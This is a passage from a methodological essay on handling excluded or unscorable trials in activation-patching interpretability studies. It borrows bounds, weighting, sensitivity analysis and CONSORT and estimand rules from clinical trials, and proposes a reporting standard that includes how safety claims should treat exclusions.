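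*A matching framework for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) orders the remaining options by how much they assume. Bounds assume the least and give a range. Sensitivity analysis gives a separate result for each of several assumptions about the excluded cases. Methods that produce a single estimate, such as reweighting, assume the most.

### Worst-case bounds

The simplest bounds come from giving every missing score its lowest possible value, then its highest. For scores between 0 and 1:

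lower bound = fraction retained × average score of retained trials

upper bound = lower bound + fraction dropped

In the example with 100 easy and 100 hard inputs, the patch changed 100 answers, 42 of them to the answer that mechanism P predicts. P's share of all trials therefore lies between 21 per cent (42/200) and 71 per cent (142/200), so we can't tell from the data whether the model uses P on most inputs.

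The distance between the bounds equals the fraction of trials dropped, so the bounds are most useful when few scores are missing. Pan and Pan counted GLM-5.3's 72 unreadable answers out of 1,000 as non-compliant and reported a compliance rate of 50.7 per cent. If all 72 had been compliant, the rate would have been 57.9 per cent.

The same approach puts bounds on the selection gap. GLM-5.3 had solved the original problem in 31 of those 72 trials but not in the other 41. The gap ranges from 3.3 points, if only the 41 were compliant, to 10.3 points, if only the 31 were. The missing answers therefore can't explain why this model complied more often on problems it had solved.

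Worst-case bounds on an average require a score with fixed limits, which a logit difference doesn't have. A researcher can still bound the median. If a fifth of the scores are missing, the median score across all trials lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the retained scores, however extreme the missing ones are.

These bounds also assume that each missing score exists, so they don't apply to gibberish.

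### Trimming bounds

For outcomes that don't exist for everyone, *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification* (Zhang and Rubin, 2003) bounds the effect among always-survivors instead. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) introduced a simple way to calculate such bounds by trimming one group's results. Lee's bounds suggested that Job Corps, a large US training programme, raised wages.

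The example with 100 harmful requests shows how trimming works. Suppose a reader knows only the totals: 90 valid outputs without the patch, 36 of them harmful, and 60 valid outputs with it, 12 of them harmful. Under monotonicity, the patch never makes an invalid output valid, so:

1. The 60 prompts with valid patched outputs are exactly the always-valid prompts. Their harmful rate with the patch is 12/60, or 20 per cent.
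2. The same 60 prompts are among the 90 with valid unpatched outputs. The reader has to remove the other 30 but doesn't know which they are.
3. If all 30 were harmless, the remaining 60 include all 36 harmful outputs, a rate of 60 per cent. If all 30 were harmful, only 6 of the remaining 60 are harmful, a rate of 10 per cent.
4. The survivor average causal effect therefore lies between 20 − 60 = −40 and 20 − 10 = +10 percentage points.

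For a continuous score, the reader would sort the 90 unpatched results and remove the lowest third, then do the same with the highest third. In general:

fraction to trim = 1 − (valid rate with the patch / valid rate without it)

In *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*, Imai (2008) proves that bounds of this kind are sharp, meaning that no narrower range can be derived from the totals and the stated assumptions. In this example, the true effect is zero according to the full data, but a reader with only the totals can't rule out a large fall or a modest rise in harmful answers.

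Without monotonicity, the patch may also have made some outputs readable. The bounds then depend on how many prompts are valid only with the patch:

| Valid only with the patch | Always valid | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −40 points | +10 points |
| 2 | 58 | −45 points | +14 points |
| 5 | 55 | −53 points | +20 points |
| 10 | 50 | −68 points | +24 points |

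The last row is the limit because only ten prompts had invalid outputs without the patch. At the low end, ten of the 12 harmful patched outputs come from those ten prompts. The 50 always-valid prompts then have 2 harmful outputs with the patch (4 per cent) and as many as 36 without it (72 per cent). At the high end, the rates are 24 per cent with the patch and zero without it.

### When monotonicity is plausible

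If nearly every output is valid without a patch, the patch can make few invalid outputs valid. In the steering experiment by Cao and colleagues, every answer was coherent at strength 1. Raising the strength to 3 therefore couldn't make any incoherent answer coherent, so monotonicity was certain for that comparison.

The assumption is much less plausible if the study counts refusals or cut-off answers as invalid, because a patch can easily stop a refusal or shorten an answer. It is also doubtful when the study compares two patches, since each may garble the answers to different prompts. Yang and Ding (2018) raise a similar concern in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*, about a trial of two active cancer treatments. Patients lived longer on average with one treatment, but some may have lived longer with the other.

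Published totals can sometimes refute monotonicity. Imai notes that under monotonicity, the treatment that prevents deaths must have the lower death rate. Similarly, if a patch is assumed only to destroy outputs but has the higher valid rate, the assumption is false. Totals can't confirm monotonicity, however, because the rates of 90 and 60 per cent fit every row of the table above.

A reader who can run the model can test the assumption on a random sample of prompts. If none of 59 sampled prompts is valid only with the patch, the true rate of such prompts is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the 100 requests came from the same population, the row for five such prompts is a reasonable worst case, with an effect between −53 and +20 points.

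### Narrowing the bounds

Information about the inputs can narrow the bounds without any assumption that it fully explains which outputs survive. Chen, Cui and Yang (2024), in *A unified framework for bounding causal effects*, find that such covariates often help. Suppose that half of the 100 harmful requests were direct and half were framed as role-play:

| Request | Valid without the patch | Harmful without the patch | Valid with the patch | Harmful with the patch |
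|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (50) | 45 | 9 | 45 | 9 |
| Role-play (50) | 45 | 27 | 15 | 3 |

Under monotonicity, the direct requests need no trimming. For role-play, the reader has to trim 45 unpatched outputs to 15, of which anywhere from 0 to 15 could be harmful. The 60 always-valid prompts therefore produced 9 to 24 harmful outputs without the patch (15 to 40 per cent). This puts the effect between −20 and +5 points, a range half as wide as the original.

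An assumption about which inputs survive can also narrow the bounds. In medicine, people who would survive under either treatment are probably healthier than those who would survive under only one. The equivalent assumption here is that always-valid prompts are no more likely than the destroyed ones to get a harmful answer without the patch. Their unpatched harmful rate is then at most 40 per cent, the rate among all 90 valid outputs. The effect is therefore between −20 points, which is the plain difference among valid outputs, and +10 points. But there is no obvious reason why prompts that survive a patch would get fewer harmful answers without it, so a researcher would need evidence for the assumption.

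Bounds in medical trials can be wide even when the trials are large. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calculates them for the ventilator trial, where the outcome is whether patients could breathe without help by day 28. Among survivors, the plain difference in this outcome between small and traditional air volumes was −4.5 percentage points. Assuming monotonicity, the textbook finds that the effect among always-survivors lies between −17.6 and −1.9 points.

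Yang and Ding narrowed such bounds by using information about how long patients lived. Their data came from a trial of 487 men with advanced prostate cancer, who received either docetaxel with estramustine or mitoxantrone with prednisone. The outcome was whether a patient's quality of life had fallen after six months, and the trial also recorded survival at three, six and 12 months.

A patient who lived for at least a year was probably healthier at six months than one who died soon after the six-month point. Yang and Ding therefore assumed that patients who live longer are less likely to have a fall in quality of life. They also assumed that survival on one treatment predicts quality of life on that treatment better than survival on the other treatment does. They tried a series of values for the correlation between how long a patient would live on one treatment and how long on the other,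 instead of assuming monotonicity.

| Survival data used | Assumed correlation | Bounds on the effect (points) | 95% credible interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months only | Not needed | −13.0 to +2.0 | −24.1 to +15.7 |
| Three, six and 12 months | 0 | −11.0 to +0.5 | −22.6 to +12.8 |
| Three, six and 12 months | 0.2 | −9.9 to −0.8 | −21.6 to +10.6 |
| Three, six and 12 months | 0.5 | −7.7 to −2.5 | −18.7 to +8.6 |
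| Three, six and 12 months | 0.9 | −5.9 to −3.7 | −16.8 to +7.3 |

A negative effect favours docetaxel with estramustine. If the correlation is at least 0.2, the bounds exclude zero and are about 40 per cent narrower than those that use only survival at six months. The credible intervals, which also account for the small number of patients, all include zero.

Patching studies can collect similar information by running each prompt at several patch strengths and recording the strongest at which its output is readable. To use this information in the same way, a researcher would have to know whether prompts that stay readable under stronger patches tend to get more or fewer harmful answers. Yang and Ding give an example where the direction of such a relationship is unclear. People who take longer to find work may be less employable, or they may be able to afford to wait for better pay.

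Wrong assumptions can produce narrow bounds that exclude the true value. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) compares two kinds of bounds on simulated data with a known true value. Lee's bounds were very wide but consistently contained that value. Honoré and Hu's bounds were much tighter but never contained it, because their method assumed the wrong model of how cases entered the sample.

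### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting gives a single estimate for all trials by counting retained trials more heavily if others like them were likely to be dropped. It has four steps:

1. Record features of every input, including the dropped ones.
2. Estimate the probability of retention for each combination of features.
3. Give each retained trial a weight of 1 divided by that probability.
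4. Add up the weighted scores and divide by the sum of the weights.

In the 200-trial example, the patch changed 20 per cent of the easy answers and 80 per cent of the hard ones. Each affected easy trial therefore has a weight of 5, and each affected hard trial a weight of 1.25:

estimated share of P = (18 × 5 + 24 × 1.25) / (20 × 5 + 80 × 1.25) = 120/200 = 60 per cent

Weighting assumes that retained and dropped trials with the same recorded features have the same average score. It also requires some retained trials of every type. If the patch had changed no answers on easy trials, no weighting of the hard trials could make up for the missing easy ones.

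Large weights reduce precision, because a few trials then determine much of the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size for the 100 affected trials is 64. Pan and Pan lost much less precision when they reweighted GLM-5.3's 515 solved problems by number of operations, which left an effective sample size of 472. They estimated the chance of a correct answer with a logistic regression, which gave weights of up to 3.83.

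The bias was a bigger problem, since reweighting removed only 23 to 34 per cent of the selection gap. This was because the solved problems were poor substitutes for the unsolved ones. In the published counts, GLM-5.3 complied on average about 10 percentage points less often on unsolved problems than on solved problems with the same number of operations. Worst-case bounds from the solved problems alone would have been 29.9 and 78.4 per cent. They contain the true rate of 50.7 per cent but are too wide to establish whether the model usually complies.

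Reweighting can increase the error. If the model used P on only half of the 80 unaffected easy inputs, P's true share is 44 per cent. The unweighted figure of 42 per cent is then about 2 points too low, while the reweighted figure is 16 points too high.

### Principal scores

Inverse-probability weighting estimates an average over all trials. Researchers can instead weight by principal scores to estimate the effect among always-valid inputs. A principal score is the probability that an input belongs to a particular principal stratum, given its recorded features.

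For a patch that only destroys outputs, the researcher first estimates the valid rate with and without the patch for each type of input. Each valid unpatched output then has this weight:

weight = valid rate with the patch / valid rate without the patch

The weighted average of the unpatched scores estimates what the always-valid inputs would have scored without the patch. The researcher subtracts this weighted average from the plain average of the patched scores. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the general formulas and recommends calculating the standard errors with the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many random resamples of the data.

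When requests are split into direct and role-play, each direct request has a weight of 45/45 = 1 and each role-play request has a weight of 15/45 = 1/3. The weighted number of harmful unpatched outputs is 9 + 27/3 = 18 out of a total weight of 60, or 30 per cent. The rate with the patch is 20 per cent, so the estimated effect is −10 percentage points.

This estimate is closer to the true effect of zero than the plain difference of −20 points, but it is still wrong. The method assumes principal ignorability, which here means that always-valid and destroyed prompts of the same type had the same harmful rate without the patch. But if the patch had no effect on the 15 surviving role-play prompts, 3 of them had harmful answers without it, compared with 24 of the 30 it destroyed.

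Zehavi and Nevo warn that principal-score methods essentially require that the treatment not affect any shared cause of survival and the outcome. Patches may often violate this requirement. If a patch pushes an activation far outside its normal range, the same disturbance might garble some answers and change the content of others.

Estimating the scores is also difficult in medicine, where the strata are hidden. Zehavi and Nevo suggest matching similar survivors across the two groups using both their features and their scores, because two very different patients can have the same score. With a language model, a researcher can rerun a few hundred prompts in both conditions to check how well the features predict the strata.

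### Sensitivity analysis with one parameter

Reweighting assumes that retained and dropped trials of the same type are alike. A sensitivity analysis instead asks how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. In the 200-trial example, suppose that P is less common by an amount d among unaffected trials than among affected trials of the same type. The model then used P on a fraction 0.9 − d of the 80 unaffected easy inputs and 0.3 − d of the 20 unaffected hard ones:

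share of P = (42 + 80 × (0.9 − d) + 20 × (0.3 − d)) / 200 = 0.60 − 0.5d

If d is 0, the share is 60 per cent, as before. The tipping point is d = 0.20, where P loses its majority. The formula holds for d from −0.1 to 0.3, because outside this range one of the fractions would be above 1 or below 0.

Using the same d for both types is a simplification. With separate values, the share is 0.60 − 0.4 × d(easy) − 0.1 × d(hard), so the conclusion depends mainly on the easy inputs. If the hard inputs fit the original assumption exactly, P loses its majority when d(easy) reaches 0.25.

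A researcher can also express the difference as an odds ratio, which never produces a fraction below 0 or above 1. P then loses its majority if its odds are just under four times as high in affected trials as in unaffected trials of the same type.

The 100-prompt example has a similar formula. Let g be the harmful rate without the patch among the destroyed prompts minus the rate among the always-valid ones. Under monotonicity:

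effect = −0.20 + g/3

The apparent fall in harmful answers disappears at g = 0.60. This difference is large, but it is the true one in this example, where the rates were 80 and 20 per cent. A tipping point that looks extreme is therefore not enough to support a conclusion.

### Choosing a plausible range

The tipping point is informative only if the researcher has some idea of how large d could be. Yang and Ding argued for a correlation of at least 0.2, partly because survival and quality of life had a correlation of 0.22 under one treatment in their own data. Patching studies have several sources of evidence about the size of d.

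The influence of an unrecorded feature can be compared with that of difficulty, which the study did record. Suppose the researcher had not known which inputs were easy. P accounts for 42 per cent of the affected trials, and would account for 78 per cent of the unaffected ones if the mix for each type of input were the same in both groups. Difficulty alone would then have produced a difference of 36 points. If an unrecorded feature had a little over half that influence and acted in the opposite direction, P would no longer have a majority.

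The researcher can also apply a stronger patch to the unaffected inputs. Suppose it changes 40 of the 80 easy answers, 32 of them to P's answer. P's share of the changed answers is 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in the trials the original patch affected, which suggests a d of about 0.1 for easy inputs. This evidence is indirect, because a stronger patch is a different intervention and the other 40 answers still haven't changed. A continuous readout can provide more evidence by showing whether the original patch raised the logit of P's answer or L's in those trials.

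Studies that scored every trial are a third source of values for d. For GLM-5.3, the difference in compliance between solved and unsolved problems with the same number of operations was 10 points, and it ranged from −3 to +15 points depending on the number of operations. If d were 0.10 in the 200-trial example, P's share would be 55 per cent. But the GLM-5.3 figure comes from a correctness filter on arithmetic, so it is only a rough guide to unaffected trials in a patching study.

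If these sources support a range of 0 to 0.15, P's share is between 52.5 and 60 per cent, a majority throughout the range. If they can't rule out 0.25, the study hasn't established which mechanism is more common.

### Combining bounds with confidence intervals

Bounds describe uncertainty about the excluded trials, while a confidence interval describes uncertainty from testing only a sample of inputs.

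A method by Imbens and Manski, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes, combines the two. For 95 per cent confidence:

lower limit = lower bound − 1.645 × its standard error

upper limit = upper bound + 1.645 × its standard error

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because the true value can't be close to both bounds when they are far apart, so in practice the interval can miss it at only one end.

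If the 200 inputs are a random sample, the bounds of 21 and 71 per cent have standard errors of about 2.9 and 3.2 points, and the combined interval runs from 16 to 76 per cent. With 20,000 inputs and the same proportions, it would run from 20.5 to 71.5 per cent, because more trials reduce the sampling error but not the 50-point gap between the bounds, which comes from the exclusions.

In the ventilator trial, the same method widens the range from [−17.6, −1.9] to [−26.7, +3.9] points, so the data no longer rule out an effect of zero.

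In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, fewer people in the treated group produced a document for one task, so the researchers trimmed 23.7 per cent of the control group. The estimated effect on scores was −4.96, with bounds of −7.01 and −3.34. Bootstrap confidence intervals for the two bounds extended the range to between −8.70 and −1.62, so the effect remained negative after allowing for both selection and sampling uncertainty. On a second task, they trimmed 29.3 per cent, and the estimate was +0.77, with bounds of −1.58 and +1.90. Those bounds include zero, so the direction of the effect is uncertain even before allowing for sampling uncertainty. The researchers add that monotonicity is less clear for that task.

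Sampling error also affects tipping points. The reweighted share of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, so the lower limit of its 95 per cent confidence interval is just below 52 per cent. P's estimated share stays above half until d reaches 0.20, but the lower limit falls to half when d is about 0.03.

Researchers can compare the two kinds of uncertainty to decide what to do next. In the prostate cancer trial, with an assumed correlation of 0.9, the bounds were 2.2 points apart but the credible interval was 24 points wide, so more patients would have helped most. In the 200-trial example, recovering information about the unaffected trials would help far more than running new trials under the same rule.

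## What a patching study should report about excluded trials

To bound or correct a filtered result, a reader needs to know how many trials the researchers ran, how many each exclusion rule removed and what happened in the rest. Patching studies often leave some of this out. Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for 30 years, and their reporting rules are a useful starting point.

### Participant flow in medical trials

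CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a checklist that many medical journals endorse. It dates from 1996. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. Under the items that concern exclusions, authors should report:

- how many people they assigned to each group, how many received the intended treatment, and how many they analysed for the main outcome;
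- how many people each group lost after randomisation, and why;
- who each analysis includes, and in which group;
- how they handled missing data;
- for every main and secondary outcome, how many people had data and how many they analysed.

The items on who each analysis includes and on missing data are new in 2025, as is an item on where readers can find individual participants' data.

A companion paper, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, separates people who were lost to follow-up from people the researchers chose to leave out. Patching studies should likewise separate trials that couldn't be scored because the output was gibberish from trials the researcher chose to drop because the patch didn't affect them. The companion paper also warns that "protocol deviation" is not a sufficient reason for an exclusion, and advises authors to define who they analysed instead of relying on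 labels such as "per protocol". Patching studies need to define labels such as "valid prompts" and "screened runs" for the same reason.

The size of the distortion varies by study. In the experiment on politicians' letters, dropping people who didn't remember a letter moved the estimate from 13.5 points to 23.2 or 9.7, depending on whether the rule applied to one group or both. In medicine, many trials lack outcomes for more than 10 per cent of participants. If both groups lack 10 per cent of their yes-or-no outcomes, the difference between them could be off by up to 20 percentage points. The real error is probably much smaller in most trials, but researchers can't measure it without the missing outcomes.

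Trials with participant flow diagrams tend to be better reported. *Adherence to participant flow diagrams in trials on postoperative pain management* compared 240 trials that had an adequate diagram with 330 that did not. Reasons for exclusions after randomisation were missing from 45 per cent of the trials without an adequate diagram and from none of those with one. The diagrams may not be the cause, since careful researchers may be more likely to draw them. Diagrams can also be incomplete. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* examined 236 diagrams and found that 98 per cent gave the number of people randomised, but only 57 per cent gave the number excluded for not meeting the entry criteria.

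### Estimands and intercurrent events

A flow diagram shows who is missing from a result but not whether they should be missing. Drug regulators settle that question in advance by defining the estimand. Their common framework is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared guidelines for regulators and drug companies.

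An estimand in this framework has five parts. The right-hand column applies them to the study of 20-pair lists.

| Part | Example from the list study |
|---|---|
| Treatments compared | Overwriting the last token's activation at layer 18, or leaving it alone |
| Population | All 20-pair lists the template can generate |
| Variable recorded for each subject | Whether the answer matches the positional mechanism's prediction |
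| Handling of intercurrent events | An unreadable answer counts as no match |
| Summary across the population | The difference between the two proportions of matches |

Intercurrent events happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it can exist. Stopping a drug changes what a later blood test means, and a patient who has died cannot be tested. ICH treats missing data as a separate problem. A patient who leaves the study may still have a meaningful outcome that nobody recorded. In patching, undefined results differ from unmeasured ones in the same way.

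Researchers can choose among five strategies for an intercurrent event, and each has a counterpart in patching:

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In a patching study |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome whether or not the patient stopped the drug | Score the output even if the intervention failed its check |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome had the event not happened | Estimate the answer had the intervention passed its check |
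| Composite | Count the event as a bad outcome | Count gibberish as a failure |
| While on treatment | Use measurements from before the event | Score the text up to the point where it becomes unreadable |
| Principal stratum | Study patients who would avoid the event under either treatment | Study always-valid inputs |

A study may need different strategies for different events. For example, a researcher might count gibberish outputs as failures but still score outputs from interventions that failed a probe's check.

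In this framework, a sensitivity analysis changes the assumptions behind an estimate while keeping the same estimand. One example is varying the assumed results of unscored trials. Reporting an affected-trial share beside an all-trial share doesn't qualify, because the two shares measure different quantities. According to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, a summary from a training organisation for drug manufacturers, clinical trial reports should also give the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each group.

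### What interpretability researchers already have

Kadu and colleagues published a checklist for patching studies in 2026. It grew out of a problem with patching one component at a time. Suppose that patching head B raises a logit difference by 0.5. If an earlier head, A, also changes, B's contribution may no longer be 0.5, and patching each head alone generally can't reveal this. Their test adds the missing combinations:

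transport contrast = both changed − only A changed − only B changed + neither changed

Each term is a logit difference. When only A changes, the researcher holds B at its original output. If the four values are 1.5, 1.0, 2.5 and 2.0, the contrast is (1.5 − 1.0) − (2.5 − 2.0) = 0, and B adds 0.5 whether or not A has changed. If the first value is 1.2 instead, the contrast is −0.3, and B adds only 0.2 after A changes.

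They applied the test to the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, with one of its steering heads as A and one of its copying heads as B. In the median run, the typical size of the contrast was 2.62 per cent of B's usual effect, so B's effect carried over almost unchanged. In a replication on 24 new prompts, the contrast stayed within both preset limits on its size in all eight sentence templates. They could not tell whether the contrast was larger than for control heads with no known role in the task, because most control contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

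Their checklist has six points:

1. Declare the kinds of mechanism under consideration, and the coordinates used to describe the activations, before using readouts to adjust either. Record when each decision was made relative to looking at the data.
2. Save the internal states that the interventions produce, as well as the readouts.
3. Match the range of interventions before comparing two designs, and fit any data-derived coordinates on separate prompts.
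4. Test a fitted model on new combinations of interventions before trusting its error margins, and keep rejecting a hypothesis separate from estimating an effect.
5. To claim that an effect carries over, declare the states tested and the margins, run the four-way contrast, and measure numerical noise.
6. Allow for unequal variances and for results that share a source prompt, and choose suitable units of analysis, such as heads or prompts.

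The third point matters in their own data. In 105 of 185 runs with unmatched ranges, joint patching seemed to constrain some possible mechanism less than single patching did. Matching the ranges cut this to nine runs. But none of the six points covers excluded runs. The advice to record when decisions were made could apply to an exclusion rule, but a study could follow all six points without reporting how many runs it dropped.

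Another weakness is that researchers often check their results as trials come in and stop when the numbers look convincing, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, addresses this. The researcher declares a population of inputs, a population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, and a program updates an interval for the average score after each trial. With 95 per cent probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true average, so the researcher can stop at any point.

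The method can work with few trials. For a 13-head circuit on the Mary and John task, the average recovery score was about 0.97. The more efficient version of the method needed 102 trials to establish that the true average was at least 0.90, while a simpler version needed 1,875. Researchers can also sample suspected failures more often and use weights to correct for the oversampling.

Asiaee's reporting checklist has four points: state the two populations and the score, report the sequence of intervals, disclose any adaptive sampling, and allow for testing many components. None covers excluded trials, although excluding trials changes what the method certifies. If a researcher drops 10 per cent of trials and shows that the rest average at least 0.95, the average over all trials could be as low as 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Scoring every unusable trial as 0 and keeping it in the sequence fixes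 this, because the lower limit then holds for the full population.

Asiaee clips the recovery score to the range from 0 to 1, so a patch that moves the output in the wrong direction scores 0, the same as a patch that does nothing. Researchers should save the unclipped values.

### A proposed standard

The following eight points are a proposal for patching studies, not an existing standard. They combine the medical rules with the two interpretability checklists and add what those checklists lack.

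1. Give a trial-flow table for every condition, from the inputs generated to the trials scored. Show how many each rule removed, and count errors, unreadable outputs and failed checks separately.
2. State the estimand, including the population of inputs, and name one estimand as the main result before running the study.
3. For each exclusion rule, give the exact threshold and whether it uses the prompt, the unpatched run or the patched run. State whether the researchers fixed it before seeing any patched results.
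4. Report all-trial and affected-trial shares side by side, with unaffected, unexplained and invalid trials in separate rows.
5. Compare conditions on a common set of inputs, and say how many inputs that set contains.
6. Give bounds wherever trials can't be scored.
7. Release one row of data per trial, including the excluded ones, with the input, condition, random seed, output, readout and reason for any exclusion.
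8. For a safety claim, state whether it survives the least favourable treatment of the exclusions.

The table below shows the first six points for an invented extension of the list study. The researcher generates 1,250 lists, drops the 250 that the model gets wrong without a patch, and patches the rest at two layers. All the invalid answers reached the length limit, so their results are unmeasured.

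| | Layer 18 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists generated | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Dropped: wrong answer without the patch | 250 | 250 |
| Patched | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Invalid: reached the length limit | 50 | 30 |
| Unaffected | 250 | 780 |
| Changed but unexplained | 100 | 70 |
| Matched the positional mechanism | 300 | 60 |
| Matched the lexical mechanism | 200 | 40 |
| Matched the reflexive mechanism | 100 | 20 |
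| Positional share, all patched trials | 30.0% | 6.0% |
| Positional share, affected trials | 42.9% | 31.6% |
| Positional share, 940 lists valid at both layers | 31.5% | 6.2% |
| Bounds on the all-trial share | 30–35% | 6–9% |

A paper that gave only the affected-trial shares would make the two layers look fairly similar. The full table shows that patching layer 18 produces the positional answer five times as often as patching the other layer, and that neither the invalid trials nor the choice of common inputs could reverse this. Readers can also use the table to calculate the shares for a different population. Over all 1,250 lists, the positional share at layer 18 is between 24 per cent (300/1,250) and 48 per cent (600/1,250), because none or all of the 250 dropped lists could have matched.

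### Exclusions in safety claims

Safety claims need a stricter rule because the excluded trials may be the dangerous ones. If a score exists but is missing, the least favourable treatment assigns it the value that most weakens the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a steered model gives harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of requests. The developer tested 1,000 requests, could score 970 of the answers, and found nine harmful, or 0.9 per cent of those scored. If the other 30 were all harmful, the rate would be 3.9 per cent, or up to about 4.9 per cent after allowing for sampling error. That would still support the developer's claim, but not a claim of fewer than 2 per cent.

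If trials were excluded because the output was gibberish, the researcher should repeat the comparison on inputs that always produce valid output and state what users would receive instead of the gibberish. In the earlier example with 100 harmful requests, a claim that the patch made the model's answers safer would meet neither requirement.

A claim can fail this test and still be true, because almost any claim will fail when many scores are missing. The developer can still publish the result but should state which assumption about the excluded trials it depends on, so that someone deciding whether to deploy the model can judge that assumption.

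### The standard applied to a published study

Kadu and colleagues disclosed more about their exclusions than many patching studies do. Their first experiment paired each of four steering heads with each of three copying heads on three prompts, for 36 runs. Another 36 runs used control heads in place of the steering heads. In each run, they patched both heads together in 256 combinations and dropped the run if the standard deviation of the resulting logit differences was below 0.15.

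| | First experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Published head pairs kept | 31 of 36 (86%) | 281 of 288 (98%) |
| Control head pairs kept | 28 of 36 (78%) | 268 of 288 (93%) |
| Reason for each loss | Low variation or a software error; not recorded which | Low variation in all 27 |
| Result without the screen | Not reported | Same classifications |

They gave the threshold and the reason for it, and acknowledged that the screen selects runs by their readouts. The screen uses patched runs, so it can remove different prompts and copying heads from the published and control groups. In the replication, it removed 20 control runs and 7 published ones. The first experiment also lost more control runs than published ones, but software errors may account for some of those losses.

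For the first experiment, readers would still need to know which runs are missing and why. Separate results for the three prompts cover 12, 10 and 9 published runs, so all five missing runs came from two of the prompts. But the paper doesn't identify the missing heads, or show how many runs failed the screen and how many stopped because of an error.

Even so, the main result in logits would hold if the five missing runs were included. The median contrast among the 31 runs was 0.00709 logits, and the middle half of the runs lay between 0.00472 and 0.0133. Adding five runs, however extreme, would leave the median inside that range. The figure of 2.62 per cent is less certain, because it divides the contrast by the copying head's usual effect, which may be unusually small in runs that fail the screen. The median would still shift by only a few places in the ranking, and readers could calculate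 its limits from the data that Kadu and colleagues released. The largest contrast they observed, about 0.30 logits, is not limited in this way, because a single missing run could exceed it.

Exclusions also can't explain one apparent difference between the published and control runs. A test based on a model fitted to the single patches rejected the hypothesis that the two heads' effects simply add up in 26 of 31 published runs and none of the 28 control runs. Even if the test had rejected it in every excluded control run and no excluded published run, the counts would be 26 of 36 and 8 of 36, which are still far apart. The main weakness of this result is that it depends on how the error is estimated. Under five other ways of estimating it, the same test rejected the hypothesis in 8 to 16 of the 28 control runs.

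The replication comes much closer to the proposed standard. The researchers registered the analysis in advance, counted failures of the screen separately from errors, and checked the result without the screen.

The paper's largest reporting gap is in a separate analysis of 185 runs from three models. In 171 of them, joint patching was over ten times better than single patching at revealing a particular interaction between two components. All 185 runs had passed the screen, but the paper doesn't report how many failed. Including the failed runs would lower the share to half only if there were 157 of them and none showed the advantage. That seems unlikely, but reporting the number of failed runs would have settled it.

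### Costs

Much of the standard requires no new computation. Patching 1,000 prompts at 20 sites already takes 20,000 patched runs, so running every prompt once without a patch adds only 5 per cent. Keeping the prompts that a model gets wrong adds more computation, doubling the number of patched runs if the model is right about half the time.

Patching a random sample of the excluded prompts can give most of the benefit of patching them all. If a filter removes 510 of 1,000 prompts, patching 100 of the 510 estimates their mechanism share to within about 10 percentage points. Since the excluded prompts are about half of the total, this adds about 5 points of uncertainty to the overall share. For models that sample their answers, checking validity prompt by prompt takes many more runs, and a study may have enough compute to do this only for its main comparison.

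The tables also take up space. Hopewell and colleagues encourage authors to put extra detail in online supplements, and patching studies could do the same if the main text still gives the number of trials behind each main result. Releasing every output may be unwise when the outputs contain dangerous instructions. Researchers could instead publish the scores and reasons for exclusion, and give only vetted reviewers access to the text.

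Fixing rules in advance is harder, because researchers often don't know what an invalid output looks like until they have seen some. They can develop the rules on pilot prompts, then freeze them and run the main study on new prompts. If a rule has to change later, the paper should give both versions, the result under each, and the reason for the change. Medical trials also allow for such changes. Under CONSORT, researchers report important changes made after a trial began. Changing the estimand also requires amending the trial's protocol.

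Applying all eight points to every exploratory experiment would slow research for little gain. Researchers could report just the exclusion rule and the number of trials it removed when they run a quick search for interesting components, and keep the full standard for studies that compare mechanisms or support safety claims. They would also need to revise the standard as they use it. Six years after regulators adopted E9(R1), Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, still listed topics in it that needed clarification.
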